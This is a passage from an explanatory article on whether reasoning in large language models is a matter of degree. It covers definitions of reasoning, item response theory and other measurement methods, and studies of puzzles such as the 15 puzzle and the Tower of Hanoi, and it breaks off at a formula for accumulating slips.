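# Is reasoning in large language models a matter of degree?

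## What is being asked when people ask whether language models reason?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Large ones run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The newest can write software and prove theorems, which takes people a lot of reasoning, but they also get some easy questions wrong. From this record, some researchers conclude that the models reason, and others that they only imitate the reasoning in their training text. Some people object to the yes-or-no question because reasoning might come in degrees, or might be several abilities that share a name.

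A simple example shows the difficulty. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a language model on the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides fifteen numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid to put them in order. The model solved 99.9% of randomly scrambled boards. Bhatia then gave it a board one move from solved, which a six-year-old could finish. The model made a few moves, tried to slide a tile that could not move, and lost. It lost in the same way on a board that was already in order and needed no moves.

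### How the models work

Language models read and write in tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words. Bhatia's model needed only 17 tokens: one for each tile, one for the empty square and a full stop to mark the end of the game. A solved puzzle is written as a sequence, with 16 tokens for the starting board and one more for every tile moved. Bhatia used an ordinary solving program to generate a million of these sequences.

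Training consists of guessing the next token. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes how this works for ordinary text. A neural network passes its input through layers of arithmetic and produces a probability for every word in its vocabulary. A separate algorithm then adjusts the numbers inside the network, called weights, to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, had about 175 billion weights. Nobody writes the rules of grammar into such a network. Bhatia's network likewise started without the rules of the 15 puzzle, and before training it played at random, making mostly physically impossible moves. After training, on 2,996 of 3,000 test boards, it played exactly the moves the solving program would have played.

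A chain of thought is the text of intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* dates the practice to 2022, when researchers found that models did better on simple logic and mathematics problems if the prompt included worked examples, or just an instruction to think step by step. Reasoning models, which began with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, write a chain of thought without being asked. Developers usually train them to write long ones by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, and the training strengthens whatever led to right answers. A model might also combine several steps internally without writing them down, which researchers call latent reasoning.

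Calling a system a "reasoning model" does not show that it reasons. According to Quanta Magazine, the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained in 1976 that programmers who named a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" were assuming what they had to show.

Bhatia's model is tiny and was trained only on puzzle solutions, so we can't infer from it how a commercial system behaves. Whether one finds similar gaps in the best systems depends on how closely one looks. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a range of hard projects and concluded that its weak spots were no longer simple errors but something more like lapses of taste and judgment. In the same month, a Google DeepMind team, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), reported in *Humanity’s First Exam* that leading models still occasionally fail elementary tasks. Both can be right, since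 an error that occurs once in thirty attempts is easy to miss in ordinary use but shows up when someone runs the same questions many times.

### What counts as reasoning

*Beyond Accuracy* (Mondorf and Plank, 2024) gives the loosest definition in common use, calling reasoning "the process of drawing conclusions based on available information". A doctor who glances at a rash and names the disease meets this definition. So does Bhatia's model on a scrambled board, if the board counts as the information and the next move as the conclusion. But Mondorf and Plank insist that reasoning is a process, so a count of right answers cannot describe it fully.

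Quanta Magazine uses a stricter definition, under which reasoning must reach a sound conclusion through intermediate steps that follow logically from one another. The doctor's glance no longer counts as reasoning. The puzzle model's play arguably still does, because on one test board it made 88 legal moves in a row, each fitting the position left by the previous one, and finished the puzzle.

Formal reasoning is a still stricter notion. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey of the subject, describes it as explicit, rule-based manipulation of symbols and contrasts it with the intuitive judgments of everyday life. A rule in this sense holds whatever the content. In a sliding-tile puzzle, for example, only a tile next to the empty square can slide, whether the board is messy or nearly finished. Bhatia's model tried an illegal slide on the easy board, so it was not applying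 that rule everywhere.

Some researchers define reasoning by the text a model produces. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) writes it as T, A = M(x, C), where the model M takes a prompt x and a context C and produces intermediate text T and an answer A. Every reasoning model meets this definition, more or less by construction. Højer (2025) objects in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* that the field now uses "reasoning" to mean a format of output, while the dictionary sense concerns logical and systematic thinking. The objection seems fair, because the formula alone does not distinguish valid steps from padding.

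So the same model working on the same puzzle counts as reasoning under some definitions and not others. Philosophers have further arguments about what reasoning requires, but much of the public disagreement arises simply because some people set a stricter standard than others.

### The rival explanation

Those who deny that language models reason usually say that the models match patterns. Pattern matching here means answering based on similarity to training examples, without applying a rule that would hold for new cases. Memorization is its narrowest form, in which the model reproduces an answer or solution stored from training. Mondorf and Plank report that sceptics attribute the models' performance mainly to memorization of their vast training data.

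Recall and pattern matching are the natural rival explanations to reasoning because training rewards a good guess at the next token, however the network arrives at it. The training text of a large model also contains enormous numbers of problems with their solutions. On a familiar problem, then, recalling a stored answer, matching the problem to similar ones and correctly applying a rule all produce the same output. The Yale Review notes that if the test questions, or very similar ones, were in the training data, the test measures memory.

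Pure memorization is sometimes easy to rule out. The 15 puzzle has over ten trillion solvable arrangements, of which Bhatia's million training examples cover about 0.00001%, and the test boards were new to the model. Looser pattern matching is much harder to rule out, because a new board can resemble old ones in useful ways. Almost all random boards are thoroughly scrambled, and only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so the training examples included almost nothing like the board the model failed on.

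There are also heuristics, shortcuts that give the right answer on many inputs without being a general method. In *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, Metz (2026) reports that Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer, asked various chatbots whether to walk or drive to a shop 50 meters away to have a car repaired. They recommended walking. The rule "It's close, so walk" works well for most errands but fails here because the car has to get there too.

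Reasoning and pattern matching may not be the only two possibilities. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told Quanta Magazine that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval" from their training text, and that this falls "somewhere in the middle" between the two, though nearer to pattern matching.

### What can come in degrees

"It reasons to some extent" can mean at least four things.

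The claim that a language model reasons can be a claim about how often it succeeds. Kelly and colleagues repeatedly gave models small families of closely related elementary problems. The five best models scored 100% when one success among the attempts was enough, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed on every attempt at every variant. Most of the remaining errors were in reading images, so these scores don't measure reasoning alone. Psychologists would call this a gap between competence (what a system can do in principle) and performance (what it does on a given occasion).

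The statement can also be about how hard a problem the model can solve. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, proposes a strict version called the zero-error horizon, which is the largest size n such that the model solves every problem of size n or smaller. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a model since superseded, had to give only the answer, without using tools. It correctly multiplied every pair of whole numbers up to 126 but got 127 × 82 wrong. The horizon depends heavily on how size is defined. If the size of a sliding puzzle is its distance from the solution, Bhatia's model has no horizon, since it fails on the already solved board.

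Another possibility is breadth, meaning how far success carries over to cases unlike the training examples or to rewordings of the same case. A model is invariant if it gives the same answer when a problem changes in ways that do not affect its logic. Højer quantifies invariance by comparing the probabilities that the model gives to each possible next token after a prompt and after a rewording with the same logic. The largest gap that any such rewording produces between the two sets of probabilities is ε, so a model with ε = 0 is perfectly invariant. Højer adds a second quantity, δ, for rules of inference such as "if p then q; p; therefore q". The model must give the valid conclusion a probability of at least 1 − δ. Although Højer argues that language models do not reason, both quantities can take any value from 0 to 1.

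The last question is how much of a model's internal processing follows a rule. *The Model Says Walk* (2026), a study of seven models with downloadable weights, suggests what a mixture of rule-following and other processing could look like. The researchers asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash at various distances and recorded how strongly each model favored "walk". They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop. A model that applied the rule "the car must be there" would favor driving to the car wash equally at every distance, but none did. Each model's car-wash curve had much the same shape as its coffee-shop curve, shifted toward driving by a roughly constant amount. The need for the car made all seven models favor driving more, but at 100 meters the shift was too small to make six of them choose it. These measurements are of outputs, so any account of what happened inside the networks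 is an inference.

Which of two models is better at a task can depend on which of the four degrees one means. In Sato's multiplication tests on Qwen2.5, a family of Chinese models in several sizes, the version with 3 billion weights got more answers right than the version with 1.5 billion (79.3% against 75.9%, for numbers up to 99), but its zero-error horizon was shorter (15 against 20).

### Three yes-or-no claims

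The binary view is that a system either reasons or does not, with no cases in between. People defend it with claims that are logically independent of one another.

One claim is that reasoning is a distinct kind of process. Højer argues that a language model maps a stretch of text to probabilities for the next token, that its apparent logic consists of regularities in the training data, and that what it does should be called "inference" in the statistician's sense. If that is correct, no success rate would make the model a reasoner. The claim also allows for unreliable reasoning, because a child who forgets to carry a digit is still doing long multiplication. Sato interprets one model's error this way. A Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion weights gave 34 × 29 as 1006 instead of 986. The last digit is right and the total is off by exactly 20, which looks like a slip in carrying. The smallest model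 in the family answered 2 to 1 × 1, which is hard to explain by any rule of multiplication.

Another claim is that success stops at a sharp limit, with the chance of success dropping suddenly once problems become demanding enough. In 2025, researchers at Apple described "complete accuracy collapse" in reasoning models, a finding that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disputes in Quanta Magazine. A first mistake need not mark such a drop. The largest Qwen2.5 model makes its first multiplication error just past 42 but still gets 98.6% of all products up to 99 × 99 right. A sudden drop also wouldn't show what kind of process the model uses. It could happen to someone who has memorized the times tables only up to twelve, or to someone who multiplies by a sound method but runs out of paper.

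The remaining claim is that the ability switches on suddenly as developers train a model for longer or build a bigger one. Højer cites earlier work according to which certain behaviors emerge unpredictably. That is a similar but distinct claim, since an ability can grow gradually and still surprise people. A model could acquire a shallow shortcut overnight or take months to acquire a real algorithm.

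### One scale or several

The graded view is that a system can reason to a greater or lesser extent. This suggests a single scale, with a calculator or a parrot near one end and a good mathematician near the other. The multidimensional view is that "reasoning" covers several abilities, each with its own level, so no single scale ranks all systems.

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, make the argument about intelligence as a whole. They define general intelligence as the ability to achieve many goals in many environments, and call it "a massively multidimensional matter of degree". They argue that there are too many goals and environments to combine into one score without weighting them arbitrarily. For any such score, there is another, about as plausible, that ranks the same systems differently. The AI researcher François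 Chollet says more bluntly in Metz's article that AI has no general intelligence, only "a lot of different skills".

Reasoning is narrower than intelligence, and the argument applies to it only if reasoning also consists of separate abilities. Mondorf and Plank distinguish logical, mathematical and causal reasoning, and treat commonsense and scientific problems as mixtures of such abilities. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds visual, temporal and social reasoning, among others. These classifications do not show that the abilities vary independently. Andrej Karpathy, the former OpenAI researcher who coined the term "jagged intelligence" for the models' uneven record, wrote in 2024 that people's knowledge and problem-solving abilities are highly correlated and improve together from birth to adulthood. Where abilities are correlated in this way, a single score is not very misleading,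 even if it covers many of them. Whether a language model's level at one kind of reasoning predicts its level at the others is an empirical question.

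## How is partial ability measured?

Three language models could each score 60% on the same test of 100 reasoning problems in different ways. A patchy model solves the same 60 problems every time and fails the other 40, which are no harder. An erratic model has a 60% chance of solving each problem on each attempt. A capped model solves every problem up to a certain difficulty and none above it. All three are partly able, but a teacher would treat three such pupils quite differently.

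Repeating the test identifies the erratic model. Over five runs, that model solves about 99 of the 100 problems at least once but only about 8 every time, because 0.6 to the fifth power is about 0.08. The patchy and capped models solve the same 60 problems on each run. Telling those two apart requires sorting the problems by difficulty and comparing results on, say, the easier and harder halves.

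| Model | Solved at least once in five runs | Solved in all five runs | Score on the easier 50 | Score on the harder 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patchy | 60 | 60 | 60% | 60% |
| Erratic | about 99 | about 8 | 60% | 60% |
| Capped | 60 | 60 | 100% | 20% |

The difficulty ratings must be independent of the model being tested. If problems are rated "hard" because the model failed them, a model whose failures are scattered will wrongly appear to succeed up to a certain difficulty and fail beyond it. Researchers usually base the ratings on other models' results or on a written description of what each problem requires.

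Real models mix these patterns. The best models were somewhat erratic on the elementary problems that Kelly and colleagues set. They could solve every problem, but not on every attempt. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of patchiness in OpenBuddy and Smaug, two models built on the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3. Their totals on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of language and logic tasks, differ by only seven right answers out of 5,761, but OpenBuddy is better at ordering adjectives and Smaug is better at logical deductions about three objects.

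Some such differences are not differences in reasoning. Luo and colleagues also compared two versions of a smaller model, Mistral 7B, which correctly answered 109 and 113 of 250 questions about humorous edits to names. One version did about 30 percentage points better than the other when the correct option was A, and about 35 points worse when it was C.

### Item response theory

Examiners have the same problem with people, and psychologists developed item response theory to deal with it. The theory gives each test-taker an ability and each problem (or "item") a difficulty, both on one scale. In the form that Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, apply to language models, the chance P that a model solves a problem is

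P = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the problem's difficulty. The number a, called the discrimination, sets how sharply success depends on the gap between θ and b. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. It is 0.5 when x is 0, close to 1 when x is large and positive, and close to 0 when x is large and negative.

If a model has ability θ = 1 and every problem has a = 1, the model has a 50% chance of solving a problem of difficulty 1, because the gap between ability and difficulty is zero. Its chance is σ(1), or 73%, on a problem of difficulty 0 and σ(−2), or 12%, on a problem of difficulty 3. Plotting these chances against difficulty gives a difficulty curve, which slopes down gently in this case.

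Researchers can't observe θ, a or b directly, so they estimate them from a table of right and wrong answers, with a row for each model and a column for each problem. They choose the values that make the table most probable. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) adjusts the models' abilities while holding the problems' parameters fixed, then does the reverse, and repeats until the values settle. Asking a model the same question many times gives a better estimate of its success rate, but the difficulty estimates depend mainly on how many different models took the test.

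The resulting scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty changes none of the predictions, so a model with θ = 2 is not "twice as able" as one with θ = 1. Takayama and Shimizu warn that "ability" here means performance on a particular benchmark under a particular procedure, not general reasoning competence.

The discrimination a matters for the argument about sharp limits because it sets how steeply success falls as difficulty rises. For a model with θ = 1, raising the difficulty from 0.5 to 1.5 reduces success from 62% to 38% if a is 1, and from 99.3% to 0.7% if a is 10. As a increases further, the curve approaches a step, which is the capped model. But the step can be anywhere on the difficulty scale. A model with θ = 1.1 has an equally sharp limit at a slightly higher difficulty, and other models can have limits at any point in between.

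A high jumper may clear 1.80 meters almost every time and never clear 1.90, but jumping ability still varies by degree from person to person. Similarly, even if a language model's success collapses at some level of difficulty, the ability behind it may vary smoothly from one model to the next.

The formula doesn't fit models with uneven abilities well. As Luo and colleagues point out, it gives the abler of two models a higher chance of solving every problem, so it can't represent OpenBuddy and Smaug each being better at different problems. They instead place all models and problems on a map and lower a model's chance of solving problems that are far from it. When they fitted this map to BIG-Bench Hard, the problems from one navigation task fell into two clusters, one with the 145 problems whose correct answer was "No" and the other with the 105 whose correct answer was "Yes". An extra dimension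 that a statistical method finds can therefore reflect differences in how models handle certain answers rather than in a kind of reasoning.

### Could the ability be all or nothing?

Item response theory assumes that ability (θ) can take any value, so a good fit to the data can't prove that ability is continuous.

An alternative to a continuous scale is a model with discrete classes. *From Classical Probabilistic Latent Variable Models to Modern Generative AI* (2025), a survey, contrasts item response theory, which uses a continuous hidden variable, with latent class analysis, which uses a discrete one. The simplest version would have two classes, reasoners and non-reasoners, each with its own chance of solving each problem. One could compare the two approaches by fitting both to the same table with some answers withheld and checking which better predicts those answers. If two classes predicted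 them as well as a continuous scale did, the test would give no reason to use the scale.

Liu, Xu and Gu (2026) give a richer discrete account in *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*. They analyzed the answers of 2,765 language models to 903 competition-style mathematics problems. In their account, a model either has or lacks each of 28 skills, such as solving equations, and each problem requires one or more of them. They estimate that a model with all the required skills solves a problem 53% of the time on average, and that a model lacking at least one solves it 15% of the time. This large gap doesn't show that the skills are all or nothing, because the method would classify models as having or lacking each skill even if skills came in degrees. Models classified as having all the required skills also fail nearly half the time, so the discrete account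 still leaves room for partial success.

Even a fair comparison between continuous and categorical models might not settle the matter. *On the structure of psychoeducational constructs*, which deals with the same question in educational psychology, notes that many continuous models have discrete counterparts that fit the data equally well. *Probing the overarching continuum theory*, a study of children with autism or ADHD, cites a 2016 criticism by Borsboom and colleagues that researchers tend to count evidence for categories as evidence against a continuum, and so overlook hybrids of the two. Language models might fit such a hybrid, with reasoning models forming a separate class but still differing widely from one another.

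### Rating what a problem demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates problems by what they demand of the solver, whereas item response theory treats a problem as hard if the models in the study tend to fail it. The paper uses 18 scales that run from level 0 to level 5 and above, with a description and three sample problems for each level. Eleven of the scales cover mental abilities, including logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning and understanding other people's minds. Five cover fields of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual a problem is and how long it takes. A question that asks what follows from four premises such as "all A are B" and "some B are C" might get a 4 for logical reasoning and a 0 for understanding other people's minds.

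OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 16,108 problems from 20 benchmarks. Five people rated a sample and agreed on consensus ratings, and GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with theirs. Zhou and colleagues then gave the problems to 15 language models. The weakest, an old OpenAI model called Babbage-002, got 10% right, and the strongest, OpenAI's o1, got 84%. All 15 are now well behind the best systems, so the study is more useful for its method than for its rankings.

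To measure a model's knowledge of natural science, for example, the researchers plotted its success rate against the level of that knowledge each problem demanded, using only problems on which no other demand was higher. They fitted a logistic curve, the same S-shape as in item response theory, and defined the model's ability as the level at which it succeeds 50% of the time. For the version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights, this level was 4.3. The model is more likely to succeed than fail on problems below 4.3, though it still fails some of them, and more likely to fail on problems above it.

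An ability of this kind is more stable than a score. Llama got 62% of those science problems right. If someone added 500 copies of every level-5 problem to the test, its score would drop below 40%, but its success rate at each level and its ability of 4.3 would stay the same. Adding other models to the study doesn't change the ability either, whereas it can in item response theory.

The 50% point hides the difference between the patchy and the erratic model. A model that gets half the problems right at a given level could always solve the same half, or it could solve each problem half the time, and finding out would require repeating the test. The shape of the curves also depends partly on how the researchers fitted them. They added an artificial point with no successes at level 20 and gave it half of the total weight, so every curve has to fall eventually. Some of the best models have abilities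 above 5, where there are few or no problems, so these figures are extrapolations.

The curves for attention were steep and similar across all the models, with success dropping around levels 3 to 4, while those for knowledge of social science were flatter and differed widely between models. Partial ability can therefore look more like a sharp limit in one area and more like a gradual decline in another, even in the same model.

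A model's abilities on the knowledge scales depended mostly on its size. Reasoning models, which use chain of thought, were clearly better than other models at logical and quantitative reasoning, picking out relevant information, and understanding minds (though only about 300 problems tested the last of these). Even a reasoning model with only 7 billion weights, which developers had trained on the output of a larger one, had an advantage. It got 55.5% of all the problems right, against 46.3% for a Llama model with 11 billion weights and no such training. Increasing model size improved ability less and less, and the two largest Llama models differed little in ability.

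This partly supports the multidimensional view. If larger models know more and models trained to write out steps reason better, a large ordinary model can score higher than a small reasoning model on knowledge and lower on reasoning. But the reasoning models differed from the others in their training as well as in their written steps, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the steps.

If the demands of a problem determine whether a model will solve it, they should help predict the model's success on new problems. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program to predict each model's successes from the 18 ratings plus a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. Given one problem that the model had solved and one that it had failed, the program rated the solved one as the more likely success about 84% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was 81% for kinds of task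 that the program had not seen and 75% for entirely new benchmarks. So models' successes are far from random, but the ratings leave a good deal of patchiness unexplained. For example, Bhatia's model failed a 15 puzzle that was one move from the end, which would surely get a very low rating for difficulty.

### When many easy parts make a hard problem

Zhou and colleagues also describe how tests can make models look worse at reasoning than they are. Suppose an exercise consists of ten simple additions and earns a mark only if all ten are right. A model that gets each addition right 95% of the time, independently of the others, will earn the mark about 60% of the time (0.95^10 ≈ 0.6). The exercise is harder than a single addition but requires no more skill with numbers. Zhou and colleagues call combining items in this way amalgamation, and say that test designers often use it to make benchmarks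 harder.

One of the 18 scales, volume, accounts for a problem's length. It rises with the logarithm of the time a fully competent person would need to read and complete the problem. Ten additions have a higher volume than one but require the same level of quantitative reasoning. If small errors add up over the ten, as they also do over long tasks, someone who looked only at the score might conclude that the model has reached the limit of its arithmetic ability. Marking all ten together can also make steady improvement look sudden.

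Other features of tests overstate a model's ability. Models may have memorized very common problems, so Zhou and colleagues use a scale for how unusual a problem is. A model that knows nothing also has a 25% chance of guessing the right answer to a multiple-choice question with four options.

It is less clear how to treat a long proof than ten separate sums, because the steps of a proof depend on one another, and seeing how they fit together is surely part of reasoning. A long problem can be hard partly because there is more to get right and partly because its parts have to connect. The time a person would need to solve it doesn't show how much each contributes to the difficulty.

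### One ability or two?

Item response theory can also estimate several abilities for each model instead of one. Krumdick and colleagues did this with the answers of 65 language models to 109,564 problems. Their version has one general ability that counts toward every problem, plus several others that count more for some problems than for others. After seeing a new model's answers to only 16 problems, it predicted the model's scores on 112 other tasks with an average error of less than 7 percentage points. A version with a single ability predicted less accurately, but the general ability still contributed a lot to the predictions. This suggests that a single scale is a reasonable first approximation that several scales improve on, though Krumdick and colleagues left reasoning models out of their main analysis.

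Statistics alone don't reveal what the extra abilities are. In *SkillEval*, Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026) took an existing method that uses hundreds of unnamed abilities and trained it several times on the same answers. The values it gave a particular ability in one run did not correlate with those in the next. Rotating the results to match as closely as possible raised the correlation only to between 0.10 and 0.43, depending on the number of abilities. When they tied each ability in their own method to a named skill and to the problems requiring it, the correlation between runs was 0.96. Naming the abilities made the profile reproducible, but it made predictions of answers to new problems somewhat less accurate.

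*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two abilities involved in planning, which means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. The study used 1,040 problems of eight kinds. Some kinds concern the next move, such as which actions are possible now and what they would change. Others concern everything that could happen later, such as whether some fact can ever become true. In the 15 puzzle, the first ability is seeing which tiles can slide, and the second is knowing whether any series of slides leads to a given arrangement.

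Huang and colleagues compared two ways in which abilities might combine. In one, the chances of success multiply:

P = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Suppose a problem has two parts that draw on different abilities, and a model has a 90% chance of managing the first and a 20% chance of managing the second. If it needs both, its chance of solving the problem is 0.9 × 0.2, or 18%. The alternative is to add the logits, the logarithms of the odds, which is equivalent to multiplying the odds. The odds here are 9 to 1 and 1 to 4, so their product is 9 to 4, or a chance of about 69%.

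When abilities add, strength in one makes up for weakness in the other, so raising the 90% to 99% would lift the combined chance from 69% to 96%. When they multiply, the same improvement lifts it only from 18% to 20%, so a developer could make a model much better at one ability and see almost no change in how many problems it solves.

The version with two multiplying abilities had the best AIC and BIC, two standard measures of fit that include a penalty for extra parameters. Lower values are better. AIC was 20,978 for two multiplying abilities and 21,245 for a single ability, and BIC was 21,408 and 21,460. The BIC result is fragile because the penalty depends on the sample size. The published values correspond to a sample of nine, the number of different language models in that analysis, but each model was tested under three conditions, which makes 27 test-takers. With a sample of 27, BIC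 would be lower for a single ability, at about 22,700 compared with 23,800 for two.

Predictions of hidden answers are easier to interpret. A statistical model with two abilities that multiply together predicted 86.1% of them correctly, and one with a single ability predicted 84.7%, so a single scale seems to miss something, though not much. Using three or four abilities gave very slightly better predictions than using two.

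The case for multiplying abilities rather than adding them is weaker than it looks. The version that adds two abilities predicted 84.7% of hidden answers, no better than a version with a single ability. This was almost inevitable because, in the formula Huang and colleagues give, both abilities count equally on every problem, so the prediction depends only on their sum, which acts as a single ability. A version like that of Krumdick and colleagues, in which the abilities' weights vary from problem to problem, would have been a fairer comparison.

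Huang and colleagues call one of the two abilities "operational reasoning", because it matters most for problems about the next move, and the other "structural enumeration", because it matters most for problems about what can ever happen. Operational reasoning improved strongly with model size and with chain of thought. Structural enumeration hardly changed with size and was, if anything, slightly lower with chain of thought. It also didn't improve when the models could keep notes in files as they searched.

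An experiment gives some independent support for separating structural ability from operational ability. The researchers gave a model with 27 billion weights a correct list of everything that could become true in each problem. Its success on questions about which facts are reachable rose from 55% to 70%. Its estimated structural ability rose too, but its operational ability didn't clearly change. A false list lowered its success by 23 points, and irrelevant text of the same length made no difference. So the model could use a list that it was apparently unable to produce. But on questions about what must become true on the way to the goal, which also test structural ability, the correct list left success about the same.

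Small improvements are also hard to see on problems that almost every model fails. On one of the structural tasks, finding an action that can never become possible, the models were right only about 3% of the time. No model in the study had more than 27 billion weights, and Huang and colleagues say that larger ones may have structural abilities that these lack.

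## Why do models solve short problems and fail longer ones of the same kind?

Adding two 50-digit numbers takes the same rule as adding two 5-digit numbers, applied ten times as often. Language models often solve the short version of a problem like this and fail the long one. Perhaps they never learned the rule, and solve short problems because those resemble their training examples. Or perhaps they do apply the rule but occasionally make an error, and a long problem gives them more chances to make one. Scores fall with length in both cases, so we can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is right.

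Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, argued that the models lack the general rule for solving these problems. They tested three kinds of problem that combine many simple steps: multiplication, logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and choosing numbers from a list to get the largest sum without taking two neighbors. GPT-4 got only 59% of three-digit multiplications right. After further training on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, GPT-3 was nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it had practiced but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples spelled out every intermediate step.

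Dziri and colleagues then broke the problems into intermediate calculations and counted how often each had occurred in the training examples. The calculations behind right answers had occurred much more often than those behind wrong ones. They concluded that models match fragments of solutions they have seen instead of composing steps. The correlation fits that conclusion, but a model that had learned to calculate would also be most accurate at what it had practiced most. Their check of the written working is stronger evidence. In multiplications of a four-digit number by a two-digit one, a size missing from the training examples, 82% of the right answers followed working that contained at least one error, so those answers can't have come from the written calculation alone.

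### The Apple puzzles

GPT-3 and GPT-4 were not reasoning models. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, tested reasoning models in a similar way, using four puzzles that could be made larger without changing the rules.

| Puzzle | Task | Moves in the shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of n disks to another peg, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
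| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers on a row with one empty square, by sliding forward or jumping a checker of the other color | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for n = 3 |
| Blocks World | Rearrange n stacked blocks into a given order, moving only the top block of a stack | roughly proportional to n |

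The models had to write out every move without running code. They tried each puzzle size 25 times, and a simulator checked each move, so one illegal move made the whole solution a failure. The main comparison was between related models with and without a long chain of thought: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and off, and DeepSeek's R1 and V3.

On small puzzles, the ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did clearly better. On large ones, every model scored about zero, so a long chain of thought only moved the collapse to larger puzzles. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks.

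Two other findings suggested that this was more than an accumulation of small mistakes. As the puzzles grew, the reasoning models at first wrote longer chains of thought. Near the size at which the models collapsed, the chains shortened, although the models mostly had plenty of their 64,000-token allowance left. The shortening was strongest in OpenAI's o3-mini and weaker in Claude. The models also failed at about the same size when the prompt included a procedure for solving the puzzle, although following a procedure ought to be easier than finding a solution.

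The experiment with supplied procedures has a weakness on each of its two puzzles. The Tower of Hanoi procedure is a standard programming exercise, so the models probably knew it already and had little to gain from being given it. For Checker Jumping, the prompt described a search that tries each legal move in turn and backs up from dead ends. Carrying out that search by hand can take many more steps than the solution contains.

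Claude also sometimes made over 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. In the shortest solutions, the first 1,023 moves for twelve disks are identical to the whole solution for ten, so Claude was getting moves wrong that it had made correctly with ten disks. Random slips could produce this in a single run, but if it happened regularly, it would mean that the model does not apply one procedure equally well to both sizes.

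### Objections and further tests

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), argues that the collapse was mainly due to the design of the tests. Anthropic's Claude Opus largely wrote this short paper.

Lawsen objects that a long solution may not fit within a model's output limit. At about 10 tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit allows Tower of Hanoi solutions for at most 12 or 13 disks. An earlier draft put the maximum at six or seven disks because it assumed that models rewrite the full list of moves at every step, but commenters pointed out that they don't. Lawsen now argues that models choose to stop early, and cites one that stopped "to avoid making this too long". Shojaee and colleagues answer that with eight disks, which take 255 moves, the first wrong move typically comes around move 40 or 50. A model that ran out of room or stopped early would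 leave a correct but unfinished list. Output limits therefore don't explain why the collapse starts where it does, though stopping early might account for some failures on larger puzzles and for part of the drop in effort.

Lawsen also found that the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three have no solution, yet the models got zero for not finding one. The Apple team accepted this and dropped those cases. But the models had mostly failed at three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves.

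Another complaint is about the ban on code. Lawsen asked four models to write a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which has 32,767 moves. They did so with very high accuracy, though Lawsen ran too few trials to give a firm figure. Shojaee and colleagues reply that a teacher who asks students to solve integrals by hand already knows that software can solve them. Both sides have a point, because the two tests measure different things. Writing the program requires knowing the method, which a model could have memorized, while listing the moves requires carrying it out reliably. A model can evidently be much better at one than the other.

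Models can fail longer Tower of Hanoi puzzles even when a program keeps track of the disks for them, so losing track may not explain the failures. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) had models play one move at a time. A program blocked illegal moves and reported the new position after every move, and the models could see the full history of the game. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1, both without long chains of thought, collapsed at fewer disks than when they wrote the whole solution at once. They got stuck in loops, returning to earlier positions and repeating the same moves.

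Su and colleagues suggest that writing a solution all at once lets a model reproduce a sequence it has memorized. The loops look more like a sign of a missing method than like occasional slips, since a player with a method could look at the board and continue. But the usual method for the Tower of Hanoi starts with all the disks stacked on one peg, and one legal but mistaken move leads to positions that the method doesn't cover. The study also used only two models and ran each test once.

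Language models usually pick each token partly at random, and over thousands of tokens an unlucky pick is likely. The Apple team turned this randomness off in DeepSeek-R1, and the model's accuracy still collapsed. It did slightly worse on the Tower of Hanoi: it solved none of the eight-disk puzzles, compared with 18% with the randomness on. If slips cause the collapse, most of them must come from the network's calculations.

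### How slips add up

The simplest model of slips assumes that a language model gets each step wrong with probability p, independently of the other steps, and that a single mistake ruins the answer. Its chance of completing n steps is then

accuracy = (1 − p)ⁿ

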